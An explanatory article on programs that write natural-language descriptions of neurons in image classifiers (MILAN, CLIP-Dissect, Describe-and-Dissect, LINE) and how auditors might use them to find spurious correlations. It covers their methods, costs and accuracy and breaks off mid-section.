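# Auditing image classifiers with automatically written neuron descriptions

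## What could a description of a neuron tell an auditor?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "cow" or "ski resort". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations. A training procedure adjusts the settings of these operations, called weights, until the network gives the right labels for a large set of example pictures. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network applies. People who want to know whether the rule is sound can measure how often the labels are right, or they can study the network's parts. Neuron descriptions are a tool for studying the parts. A program records which pictures make one part of the network respond, then writes a word, phrase or sentence for what those pictures have in common. An audit is a search of a trained model for features or behaviour that its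 users did not intend, and these descriptions are meant to make that search easier.

### Neurons, activations and ablation

Many of the networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer holds a set of small filters and slides each one across the whole picture or the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that are high where the input matches the filter's pattern and low elsewhere. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) follows the usual convention of counting one channel as one neuron, because every number in it comes from the same filter weights. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into patches, and its layers alternate between mixing information across patches and passing each patch through a small fully connected network. In a transformer, a neuron is one hidden unit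 of that fully connected network. Many papers call neurons "units".

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a picture or a region of one. To find out what drives a neuron, researchers run a collection of pictures (the probing dataset) through the network, record the activations and keep the pictures that produce the strongest ones. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) define the exemplar set of neuron $i$ as all inputs whose activation exceeds a threshold, $E_i = \{x : f_i(x) > \eta_i\}$. In practice they keep 15 pictures per neuron and mark the active regions on each. If the probing dataset contains no snow, a neuron that responds to snow will appear to respond to something else. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) count this dependence on the dataset's contents as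 a limit of every method that starts from a dataset.

An exemplar set covers only what goes into a neuron. The standard way to find out what the network does with the neuron's output is ablation, which means setting that output to zero and measuring what changes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did this to a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The four neurons whose removal most reduced accuracy on the class "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without those four, out of 512 in the last convolutional layer, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the 20 most important neurons, it fell to 53.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

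In that last test, accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%, so anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would have thought the 20 neurons did almost nothing. This may help to explain an earlier result, described in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), that removing neurons selective for one class seemed to reduce overall accuracy no more than removing others.

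### Cows, grass and test accuracy

In photographs, cows mostly stand on grass. This link between grass and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation, because it holds in the training data but is not part of what the label means. A classifier takes a shortcut when it uses such a link to predict. *UNMASK* (2026), a work on text classifiers, makes the same distinction formally. An attribute $a$ correlates with a label $y$ when $P(y \mid a) \neq P(y)$ in the training data, and a trained model may exploit only some of these attributes. The formula alone is too broad to define a spurious correlation, since horns meet it for cows just as grass does. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) adds the missing condition that the feature has no causal tie to the label.

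The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), in which the researchers gave photographs to a commercial tagging service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two photographs of cows at the seaside, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no cow. Three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, but the researchers also measured the effect with pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that biologists leave in the wild. Their classifier mislabelled 19.06% of animal pictures from locations it had seen in training and 41.04% from new locations. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. The rate for new locations was still more than twice as high, so the scenery around the animal is probably not the whole explanation.

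Ordinary testing misses shortcuts because the test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows the problem with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. A network could solve the task by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position, and testing it on pictures with the same arrangement would not reveal which rule it used. The network had learned position, and it did no better than guessing once the researchers broke the link between position and label.

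Waterbirds, a common benchmark made by pasting birds onto backgrounds of water or land, illustrates the same point with numbers. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of these pictures, and on about 95% of any test pictures with the same mix. Roder and Schweighofer trained a standard convolutional network on the set and measured 93.6% accuracy overall, but 74.9% in the worst of the four groups. Calculating the lower figure required knowing beforehand to sort the pictures by background.

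An auditor often doesn't know which flaw to test for, and good accuracy doesn't reveal it. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026), two classifiers both did well on a task about glasses while relying on different features, including quite different spurious ones. Räuker and colleagues think the main advantage of looking inside a network is that people can search for flaws without first deciding which one to test for. Whether neuron labels make this possible depends partly on where the labels come from.

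### How researchers labelled neurons before 2022

At first, people described neurons by eye. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, paid online workers to look at the 60 picture segments that most strongly activated a neuron, name the common theme in their own words and mark the segments that did not fit. For around 60% of the neurons in each layer, the label fitted more than 75% of the segments. Workers could report anything they could see and name, but somebody has to repeat the exercise for every neuron of every new network.

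Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the job. They assembled Broden, a dataset with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. Their procedure labels a neuron in four steps:

1. Run every Broden picture through the network and record the neuron's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of those activations exceed, enlarge the activation grid to the size of the picture, and mark the region above the threshold.
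3. Compare the marked region $M$ with the region $L_c$ that shows concept $c$, for each concept in turn. The score is intersection over union, with both sums running over the dataset:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum |M \cap L_c|}{\sum |M \cup L_c|}$$

4. Give the neuron the concept with the highest score, provided that the score exceeds 0.04.

A low overlap can still be informative, even though a threshold of 0.04 looks very lax. In the 2020 study of scene neurons, one neuron scored only 0.09 for "airplane", yet its activation alone separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy. Among neurons that people could interpret, human raters accepted 71% of the 2017 automatic labels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early classifier, and 37% in the first. For labels that people had written, the figures were 91% and 82%.

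One word is often not enough to describe what a neuron detects. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the list of concepts and the overlap score but searched for logical formulas that join the concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The search starts from single concepts, then repeatedly adds one concept to each of the ten best formulas and keeps the ten best results. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring". The longer formula included pitches, volleyball courts, tennis courts and baseball fields and excluded football fields, which makes the neuron a detector of sports grounds. Over a whole layer, formulas of up to ten concepts raised the mean overlap from 0.059 to 0.099. The method still needs pictures with every concept outlined, and, as *CoSy* (2024) notes, it applies mainly to convolutional neurons.

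Both procedures return whichever entry, or formula over entries, scores best, so they cannot return a concept that nobody put on the list. Bau and colleagues noted in 2017 that a neuron matching a perfectly understandable concept will score badly if Broden lacks that concept. The neuron may also receive the nearest available label, which is worse for an auditor because the label looks like a finding. Network Dissection labelled one neuron "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". For another neuron, Mu and Andreas got the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". They had to look at the pictures to recognise the neuron as a detector of vertical rails, which Broden does not annotate.

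Longer concept lists help only to a point, because a list drawn up in advance is likely to miss an unexpected shortcut. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) lets users add concepts after a first pass, but someone must still think of them. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed list, has a language model propose more concepts, and tests them by generating images and measuring the neuron's activation. The paper reports that, on average, 25% of the concepts were ones that predefined vocabularies had missed. One neuron's description changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting".

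### From a description to a finding

In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues introduced MILAN, a program that describes neurons in its own phrases instead of choosing from a list. They used the descriptions to estimate which kinds of feature are important to a classifier, and to audit networks trained on pictures with blurred faces for neurons that still respond to faces. When text in the pictures was spuriously correlated with the label, they also edited the classifier by deleting neurons that respond to text.

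For all three uses, a description must do more than fit some pictures. Srivastava and colleagues imagine an auditor who checks a vision model for bias by looking for neurons that activate for particular skin colours. A simpler case is an auditor who finds a neuron described as "grass" in a classifier of farm animals. Before she can report a shortcut and recommend deleting the neuron, five claims must hold, and each needs its own evidence.

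1. The description is right: grass does activate the neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show how a check can go wrong with an imaginary neuron that fires for pets. Given pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it fires for the first three. The label "animal" fits every picture that activates the neuron, so a rater who sees only those pictures gives it full marks, although half of the animals leave the neuron silent. The auditor therefore needs to try pictures of grass from outside the exemplar set.

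2. The neuron responds to little else. If she labels the same pet neuron "dog", every dog does activate it, but a third of the pictures that activate it show a cat. Her grass neuron might also fire for green carpet, or for something unrelated to grass (researchers call such a neuron polysemantic). She has to look at weaker activations as well as the strongest, and at a wide range of pictures.

3. The classifier uses the neuron. Most descriptions, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, approximate only the step from input to activation, and everything after that step is outside their scope. Some neurons can go without any loss to the network; Räuker and colleagues call them frivolous. Ablation is the natural test, with measurements class by class. A null result is weaker evidence than it looks, since the effect of removing one neuron can depend on which others stay in place.

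4. The use is unwanted. Nothing inside the network can settle this. The ski-resort classifier depended on a snow neuron, which seems reasonable until somebody wants to recognise ski resorts in July. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder. The evidence has to come from the purpose of the classifier and the conditions in which people will use it: reliance on grass may do no harm on a camera that never leaves one pasture.

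5. Removing the neuron helps. Ablation can show that a classifier depends on a neuron while only making the classifier worse, as it did for ski resorts. To justify a deletion, the auditor needs pictures in which the correlation fails, such as cows on beaches and grass without cows, and she should not have used those pictures to choose the neuron. Accuracy on them has to rise by enough to be worth whatever the classifier loses on cows in a field.

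## How does a program write a description of a neuron?

MILAN, short for "mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons", works like a program that captions photographs, except that it describes a set of photographs together. It takes a neuron's exemplar set, 15 photographs with the active regions marked, and writes a phrase for what those regions have in common. It learned to do this from descriptions that people had written for other neurons. Later programs don't need such descriptions because they use general-purpose models that already connect pictures with text. Some of them also run the network again to check the phrase, a step that matters to an auditor and that MILAN doesn't include.

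### Sixty thousand descriptions written by hand

To train a program to describe neurons, the researchers needed sets of image regions, each paired with a description of what its regions share. Existing caption collections didn't include these, because a normal caption describes one whole scene, whereas a neuron may respond to an edge or a texture that appears in fifteen unrelated scenes. So the researchers collected their own dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, which *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* describes in detail.

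The researchers took 20,272 neurons from seven networks. Six came from three designs: AlexNet, the much deeper classifier ResNet-152, and BigGAN, which generates pictures. Each design was trained once on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects and animals, and once on Places365, a collection of scenes. The seventh network was DINO, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet pictures without their labels. They set each neuron's threshold at the 99th percentile of its activations, so a region counts as active only when the neuron's output there is in its top 1%.

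Three online workers then described each exemplar set. They were told to summarise everything inside the highlighted regions in one sentence, and warned that the regions "might show several different things". Each description took about 30 seconds and paid 8 cents. The whole dataset took around 500 hours of work and cost a little under $5,000 in wages, which is cheap compared with Broden's pixel-by-pixel labels.

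The workers sometimes described the same neuron at different levels of generality. For one neuron in ResNet-152, one worker wrote "brown snakes", another "long, thin objects" and a third "chains, poles and animals". All three may be fair summaries of the same 15 pictures, but an auditor would treat a snake detector very differently from a detector of thin shapes. MILAN learns from all three descriptions. It learns only what people say about pictures, since no worker saw how the neuron behaved on anything outside the set.

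### From fifteen pictures to fifty phrases

The captioning model estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would describe the exemplar set $E$ with the phrase $d$. The researchers adapted it from Show, Attend and Tell, a captioning model from 2015. It works in four steps:

1. Run each of the 15 pictures through a ready-made classifier, ResNet-101, and keep the outputs of five of its layers. This classifier only supplies a numerical summary of the pictures; it is not the network under study. Early layers carry colour and texture and late layers carry objects, and a neuron could respond to any of these.

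2. Shrink the mask that marks the active region to the size of each layer's grid. Multiply the mask with each channel and add up the result over all positions. For picture $x_j$, with shrunken mask $m_j$ and channel $g_c$, this gives one number:

$$v_{j,c} = \sum_{\text{positions } u} m_j(u)\, g_c(x_j)(u)$$

3. Join these numbers, over all channels of the five layers, into one long list per picture.

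4. Feed the 15 lists to a recurrent network, which writes the phrase one word at a time, up to 15 words. Before each word it computes a weight for every picture, so that some pictures count for more than others in the choice of that word.

The mask in step 2 focuses the captioner on the active regions but doesn't exclude the surroundings altogether, because a single position in a late layer already summarises a wide area of the picture. This is useful when a neuron's behaviour depends on context, but it also means that a description can name something next to the active region instead of what is in it.

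There are too many possible phrases to score them all, so MILAN uses beam search. It keeps the 50 most probable beginnings of a phrase, extends each by one word, keeps the best 50, and repeats until the phrases end. The remaining 50 phrases are the candidates.

### Why the most probable phrase can lose

The phrase with the highest $p(d \mid E)$ is often a bland one. People write "animals" for a great many neurons, so "animals" is a safe guess for any set of pictures with an animal in it. MILAN corrects for this with a second model, a language model trained only on the text of the annotations. It estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would use the phrase for any neuron at all. The program then reorders the 50 candidates by

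$$\text{score}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

and returns the phrase with the highest score. The quantity is called weighted pointwise mutual information.

The paper's opening example is a neuron in a scene classifier that fires on grass near animals but not on grass without animals. The table below scores three possible descriptions of such a neuron. The probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

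| Phrase | $p(d \mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | Score with λ = 0 | Score with λ = 0.2 | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animals" | 0.20 | 0.10 | −1.61 | −1.15 | 0.69 |
| "grass near animals" | 0.12 | 0.001 | −2.12 | −0.74 | 4.79 |
| "goats behind a tractor" | 0.0005 | 0.0000001 | −7.60 | −4.38 | 8.52 |

Without any correction, "animals" scores highest. With λ = 0.2, "grass near animals" scores −0.74 and "animals" scores −1.15, so the more specific phrase comes first even though people would write it less often for these pictures. (The two phrases switch order at a λ of about 0.11.) With λ = 1, the top phrase hardly fits the pictures, and it comes first because people almost never use it for anything else. The researchers had a related problem in practice, where the correction at full strength produced clumsy language because it also penalises common words such as "the".

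Bayes's rule shows what λ controls. With λ = 1, the score equals

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d) = \log p(E \mid d) - \log p(E)$$

and $p(E)$ is the same for every phrase, so the program would choose the phrase that best predicts this particular set of pictures. With λ = 0, it would choose the phrase that a person is most likely to write. A value of 0.2 stays fairly close to the person and leans a little towards the more informative phrase.

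Reordering can only promote a phrase that is already among the 50 candidates, so if "grass near animals" drops out during the beam search, no value of λ brings it back. A more serious limit for an audit is that MILAN doesn't use the network under study once it has the exemplar set, and both probabilities are about how people talk. "Grass near animals" implies that the neuron doesn't activate for grass alone, but 15 pictures that all activate the neuron can't support that.

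MILAN can in principle write any phrase, but in practice it used a smaller vocabulary than the human workers whose descriptions it learned from. When the researchers trained versions of MILAN on parts of the dataset and applied them to the rest, these versions wrote 51,585 descriptions, which contained 1,002 different words and averaged 2.7 words each. The workers had used 1,970 different words for a single layer of 2,048 neurons. Describing an unusual shortcut may require an unusual word, so MILAN may be unable to name some shortcuts that a person could.

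### CLIP-Dissect: matching a neuron to a word list

In the same year, *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) returned to choosing from a list but removed the need for labelled pictures. It used CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on a huge number of pictures with accompanying text. One network turns a picture into a vector, and the other does the same for text. Training pushed the vectors of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart, so the inner product of a picture's vector and a word's vector measures how well the word fits the picture.

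CLIP-Dissect uses this to label a neuron in three steps:

1. Compute the inner product for every picture in the probing dataset and every word on the list. By default the list holds the 20,000 most common English words.

2. Run the same pictures through the network under study and record one number per picture, the neuron's activation averaged over all positions.

3. Find the word whose pattern of fit over the pictures is most similar to the neuron's pattern of activation.

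The result depends heavily on the measure of similarity in step 3. Plain cosine similarity over all the pictures did badly, probably because it gives too much weight to pictures that barely activate the neuron. The measure that did best, SoftWPMI, is a relative of MILAN's score:

$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_{x} \log\bigl(1 + q_x\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\bigr) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

Here $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability CLIP assigns to the word $t$, out of all the words in the list, for picture $x$. The weight $q_x$ is the assumed probability that the picture belongs in the neuron's exemplar set. A picture with $q_x = 0$ adds nothing to the sum, and one with $q_x = 1$ adds $\log p(t \mid x)$, as in a version with a fixed exemplar set. Oikarinen and Weng let the weight fall from 0.998 for the strongest picture to 0.97 for the hundredth, and set it to zero for all others.

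These values are almost identical, but they limit how much one odd picture can lower a word's score. Suppose that a word fits 99 of the pictures and doesn't fit the last one at all. With $q_x = 1$, the logarithm of that picture's near-zero probability could be enough to rule out the word. With $q_x = 0.97$, the penalty cannot exceed 3.5, and the limit for the strongest picture is 6.2.

CLIP-Dissect also corrects for common words differently from MILAN. It has no human descriptions to count, so it estimates $p(t)$ by averaging how well the word fits the exemplar sets of all neurons in the same layer. A word that suits half the layer gets a large penalty, so a neuron's label depends partly on the other neurons in its layer.

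The pictures and the words are independent, so a user can replace either. An auditor of a medical classifier could add "ruler" or "hospital tag" to the word list without outlining those objects in any picture. The method can also name things that are missing from the probing dataset. With pictures from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds, it found the correct breed for 46 of 118 output neurons that stand for dog breeds, and the correct species for 22 of 59 that stand for birds. It identified a heron neuron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because some of them look slightly more like a heron than others do, and CLIP's scores are fine enough to reflect this. MILAN could hardly do the same, since people would not mention herons when captioning those pictures.

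The word list is still a closed vocabulary. Zaigrajew and colleagues call CLIP-Dissect "open-vocabulary" because users can supply any list, and reserve "free-form" for programs that compose their own phrases. Free-form programs are more useful to an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut. Because CLIP-Dissect averages over positions, it also cannot distinguish a neuron's response to the cow from a response to the grass around it, except by comparing pictures. Oikarinen and Weng call this loss of location the main limitation of their method relative to earlier work.

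### Describe-and-Dissect: captions first, then a test

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduces Describe-and-Dissect, a program that combines three off-the-shelf models. One writes captions, one summarises text and one generates pictures.

The program first takes the pictures that activate the neuron most, crops them to their most active regions, and adds the crops to the probing dataset alongside the uncropped pictures. For one neuron in an early layer, the crops alone showed only blue, while the whole pictures suggested something aquatic.

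A captioning model called BLIP then writes a caption for each of the strongest pictures and crops. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, removes unnecessary detail from each caption and proposes five candidate descriptions of one to five words that cover "most, not necessarily all" of what the captions have in common. GPT-3.5 Turbo receives only the captions, so if BLIP leaves out the lighting, or the fact that every object is at the left edge, the candidates will probably leave it out too. MILAN's creators had collected their own captions because ordinary ones have this weakness. Bai and colleagues accept it so that they can use much larger models that need no further training.

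The last step has no counterpart in MILAN. Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text, makes ten pictures for each candidate. The program runs all 50 through the network under study and ranks them by how strongly they activate the neuron. A candidate does well if its best pictures rank near the top. In full, the score of candidate $j$ is

$$\text{score}_j = (N - \text{rank}_j) \cdot s_j$$

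where $N = 5$ is the number of candidates. The rank compares the candidates by the squared ranks of their five best pictures, and $s_j$ is the average similarity, according to CLIP, between the generated pictures and the real ones that activated the neuron. The leading candidate gets a factor of 4 and the runner-up a factor of 3, so the runner-up can win only if its pictures are at least a third more similar to the real ones. For one neuron, this step replaced the empty phrase "Visual Elements" with "colorful festive settings".

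Bai and colleagues say the new pictures help distinguish a neuron that detects a concept from one that only appears to because of a spurious correlation in the probing dataset. The auditor with the "grass" neuron needs to make a similar distinction. But the test depends on the image generator, which may well put a cow in a meadow because it learned from photographs with the same correlation. In that case a grass neuron would pass the test for "cow". A request for "a cow on a beach" would distinguish a grass neuron from a cow neuron, but Describe-and-Dissect only generates pictures for the candidate descriptions themselves.

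### LINE: repeated guesses

Describe-and-Dissect tests its five candidates once and stops. LINE, from 2026, uses the result of each test to decide what to try next. Its search for one neuron runs as follows:

1. Measure the neuron's average activation on 50 real pictures from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Put the five best class names on a scoreboard, together with five random ones for variety.

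2. Give the scoreboard to a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with instructions to propose one new concept of one to three words and to avoid its earlier proposals.

3. Generate five pictures of the concept with a newer version of Stable Diffusion, varying the camera angle and the lighting.

4. Run the pictures through the network. The neuron's average activation on them is the concept's score, which goes on the scoreboard.

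5. After ten rounds, ask the language model for one broader concept that unites the top three, score that as well, and return whichever concept has the highest score.

Zaigrajew and colleagues print the full record for the neuron whose label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". The scoreboard began with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. The language model proposed "flat surface", which scored 0.11, and then "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. It reached "weightlifting" by treating pool tables as exercise equipment. Poor reasoning does limited damage in this design because proposals are selected using the neuron's activations, but it matters more when it keeps the model from proposing a better label. In the remaining rounds, the model kept to labels about weights and bars, none of which scored higher, and its closing summary, "table-based exercise", scored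 0.66.

The final label leaves out "pool table", which still ranked second at the end, ahead of "dumbbell". Weightlifting doesn't explain that ranking. The neuron may respond to two separate things, or to a shared visual feature that the language model never proposed. The paper acknowledges that LINE tends to follow one direction and neglect others, and recommends that auditors report the whole scoreboard.

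LINE also favours narrow labels, because of how it averages activations, whereas MILAN does so because of its estimate of how common a phrase is. A broad concept such as "fruit" produces mixed pictures, some of which activate the neuron only weakly and lower the average. If a neuron responds to all birds but a little more strongly to hens, LINE picks "hen". The summary step is meant to counteract LINE's preference for narrow labels, but a summary is chosen only if its average is higher than those of the narrow concepts. In an experiment with 20 rounds instead of ten, only 4% of the final labels came from the summary step.

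Unlike the other programs, LINE never inspects the individual pictures that activate the neuron most. It uses real pictures only as averages over ImageNet classes. When a feature has little to do with any class name, the search can start in the wrong place and stay there. The researchers give this as a likely reason for LINE's weak result on "graduation attire", a feature that happens to go with the class "bathing cap". An audit for shortcuts is meant to find such incidental features, so the choice of starting list is a weakness for that purpose.

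### What the methods need and what they cost

| Method | Data collected for the method | What it can return | Activations it uses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN (2022) | About 60,000 human descriptions | Any phrase of up to 15 words | The 15 strongest pictures, with active regions | 55 min 30 s for five layers of ResNet-50 |
| CLIP-Dissect (2022) | None | One entry from a list the user supplies | The 100 strongest pictures, one number each | 3 min 50 s for the same layers |
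| Describe-and-Dissect (2024) | None | A phrase of one to five words | The strongest pictures and crops, then generated pictures | 50 generated pictures per neuron, plus calls to GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| LINE (2026) | None | A phrase of one to three words | Averages over 1,000 classes, then generated pictures | 381 to 534 seconds per neuron |

"None" in the second column needs a qualification. CLIP, BLIP and the picture generators were all trained on enormous collections of pictures and text, so the newer methods rely on far more data than MILAN does, although other people had already gathered it. MILAN is least reliable on networks whose pictures look unlike those in its own training set. The newer methods fail on kinds of images that the borrowed models learned little about. Oikarinen and Weng mention astronomical images, and Zaigrajew and colleagues mention medical and satellite images.

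None of the four methods describes a neuron's whole range of activity. CLIP-Dissect records every activation but then uses only the top 100 pictures. LINE uses class averages only to find the highest one. If a neuron fires strongly for snakes and moderately for garden hoses, any of the four will most likely describe it as "snakes", although the moderate activations may still influence the classifier's predictions.

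The newer methods keep little of MILAN's design. They use ready-made models instead of human annotations and a specially trained captioner. In Describe-and-Dissect and LINE, a language model replaces beam search as the source of candidate descriptions, and the neuron's measured response to new pictures largely replaces the probability score. MILAN is also no longer the main point of comparison for programs that write their own phrases. When Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE in 2026, they compared it with CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect and a method called INVERT, and included MILAN only in an overview of earlier work. Interpretability agents such as MAIA go further than LINE by letting the language model design its own experiments.

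The tests on new pictures are slow. The five ResNet-50 layers in the table hold 3,904 neurons, which works out to about 0.06 seconds per neuron for CLIP-Dissect and 0.85 seconds for MILAN, both on the same ageing graphics processor. At the 411 seconds per neuron measured for LINE on a ResNet-50, the same layers would take more than 18 days, even on much faster hardware. Generating pictures accounts for 88% of LINE's running time. An auditor searching a whole network would probably label every neuron with a fast method and use the slow one only on those that look suspicious. The danger is that a wrong label from the fast method can make an important neuron look harmless, so that nobody runs the slow method on it.

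## How accurate and stable are the descriptions?

Researchers have compared automatically written descriptions with phrases that people wrote for the same neurons. They have also tested whether a description predicts when a neuron fires, meaning when its activation exceeds some threshold. The two tests can rank methods differently. MILAN did better than Network Dissection when judged against human wording, but worse when judged against the neuron's activations.

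### How closely MILAN's wording matches people's

MILAN's creators scored its descriptions with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *BERTScore* as a replacement for measures that count exact word matches, where "lawn" does not count as a match for "grass" in the reference text. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a vector that depends on the surrounding words, then compares the vectors. On the outputs of 363 translation and captioning systems, it agreed with human judgements better than earlier measures did.

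Take a human description with word vectors $h_1, \dots, h_m$ and a program's description with word vectors $d_1, \dots, d_n$, all of length one. BERTScore matches each word with the most similar word in the other description and averages the results in both directions:

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \max_i\, h_i \cdot d_j, \qquad R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \max_j\, h_i \cdot d_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

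Suppose a person wrote "grass" and the program wrote "green grass". If the two uses of "grass" have a similarity of 1 and "green" has a similarity of 0.6 to "grass" (an invented value), then $P = 0.8$, $R = 1$ and $F = 0.89$, so the extra word lowers the program's score slightly.

Unrelated English phrases also get fairly high raw scores. *Story Generation from Visual Inputs* (2024) explains that users can correct for this by subtracting a baseline $b$ from the score and dividing the result by $1-b$. The MILAN scores probably include this correction, since some are close to zero. Either way, a score of .35 doesn't mean that 35% of the descriptions are right.

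In the main test, the researchers trained MILAN on all but one of the annotated networks, then used it to describe the neurons of the remaining one. The last column of the table gives the average agreement among the humans who annotated the same network.

| Network left out | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | MILAN's captioner alone | MILAN | Annotators among themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
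| AlexNet, ImageNet | .01 | .24 | .34 | .38 | .25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | .02 | .21 | .31 | .37 | .27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | .01 | .25 | .27 | .35 | .21 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | .03 | .22 | .30 | .31 | .17 |

MILAN came closest to the human descriptions on all four networks. Its correction for common phrases raised the score by .01 to .08 over the captioner alone.

The researchers also trained MILAN on one type of network and tested it on another, with scores from .27 to .35. Moving from convolutional networks to a vision transformer gave .34, about as good as moving between convolutional designs. Moving from BigGAN, an image generator, to classifiers gave the lowest score (.27), while the reverse gave .34. These results are somewhat reassuring for auditors, who will rarely examine a network that MILAN's annotators saw.

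MILAN agrees with people more than people agree with each other, with scores between people ranging from .17 to .27 across all seven networks. One likely reason is that MILAN learned to write what people typically write. For the neuron that workers called "brown snakes" and "long, thin objects", an intermediate phrase such as "long animals" may be closer to both descriptions than they are to each other. So the result doesn't show that MILAN describes neurons better than a person does.

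### Why similar wording is weak evidence

The human descriptions are themselves guesses based on 15 pictures per neuron. If workers describe a feature that those pictures share but the neuron doesn't respond to, MILAN still gets a full score for repeating their mistake. MILAN also learned its style from descriptions by the same pool of workers, whereas Compositional Explanations produces logical formulas that don't read like captions. Some of the near-zero scores for Compositional Explanations must come from that difference in form, and the researchers also mention its smaller vocabulary and complicated formulas.

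BERTScore also measures similarity in meaning only roughly. Srivastava and colleagues used it to compare pairs of MILAN descriptions. "Items with straight features" and "rounded edges in pictures" scored 0.58, although they mean nearly opposite things. "Plants" and "green grass", which could describe the same neuron, scored 0.49, barely above the 0.45 for "a table" and "body parts". After reading 500 pairs, they chose 0.642 as the cutoff for two descriptions having the same meaning. If both papers computed the score in the same way, MILAN's average scores on held-out networks and the agreement among annotators are both far below this cutoff.

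*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* calls these experiments a "sanity check" of the trained models and says they are not direct evidence of MILAN's usefulness or reliability for interpreting networks.

The researchers also report some of MILAN's failures. One AlexNet neuron fired for brass instruments, among other things. A person described it as "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", but MILAN called it "noodle dishes". For a BigGAN neuron that a person had labelled "sea life", MILAN wrote "similar color patterns". The researchers attribute such vague phrases to concepts missing from the training set. In a third case, the highlighted regions showed a crowd, but MILAN described the athletes nearby.

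These mistakes would affect an audit in different ways. A specific but wrong description like "noodle dishes" might lead the auditor to look for a shortcut that doesn't exist, but looking at the pictures would correct it. A vague description like "similar color patterns" is harder to catch, because an auditor who searches the descriptions for "fish" or "coral" won't find it. Describing the surroundings is the most awkward mistake in a search for spurious correlations, because the auditor is trying to find out whether a neuron responds to the object or to what is around it. In one of the paper's randomly chosen examples, a person described a neuron as "green animals and plants" and MILAN described it as "grass".

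MILAN's vocabulary of about 1,000 words makes vague phrases more likely. The annotators used about 4,600 and wrote longer descriptions, averaging 4.5 words.

### Neurons whose meaning is known

Each output neuron in a classifier stands for a class, so the class name is the correct description and a better standard than human opinion. Oikarinen and Weng ran three description programs on the output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They compared the descriptions with the class names using a sentence encoder, a network that turns sentences into vectors. The average similarity was 0.28 for MILAN, 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.53 for CLIP-Dissect. When they used a second encoder, from CLIP, CLIP-Dissect again scored highest, but MILAN scored slightly higher than Network Dissection.

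CLIP-Dissect's result depended heavily on its word list. Its similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.97 when the 1,000 ImageNet class names replaced the 20,000 common words. An auditor can get the same benefit only if they already know which features to list.

Output neurons are probably the easiest case, because training makes each one respond to a named concept. Hidden neurons have no such predefined concept to compare a description with. In a separate check, Oikarinen and Weng judged CLIP-Dissect's description to be a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. People usually make such judgements by looking at the pictures that activate a neuron most and asking whether the description fits them, but this method misses an important kind of error.

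### Does the description predict when the neuron fires?

A good description should fit the pictures that activate the neuron and should not fit the others. Oikarinen and colleagues express these requirements as two fractions:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{pictures that show the concept and activate the neuron}}{\text{all pictures that activate the neuron}}$$

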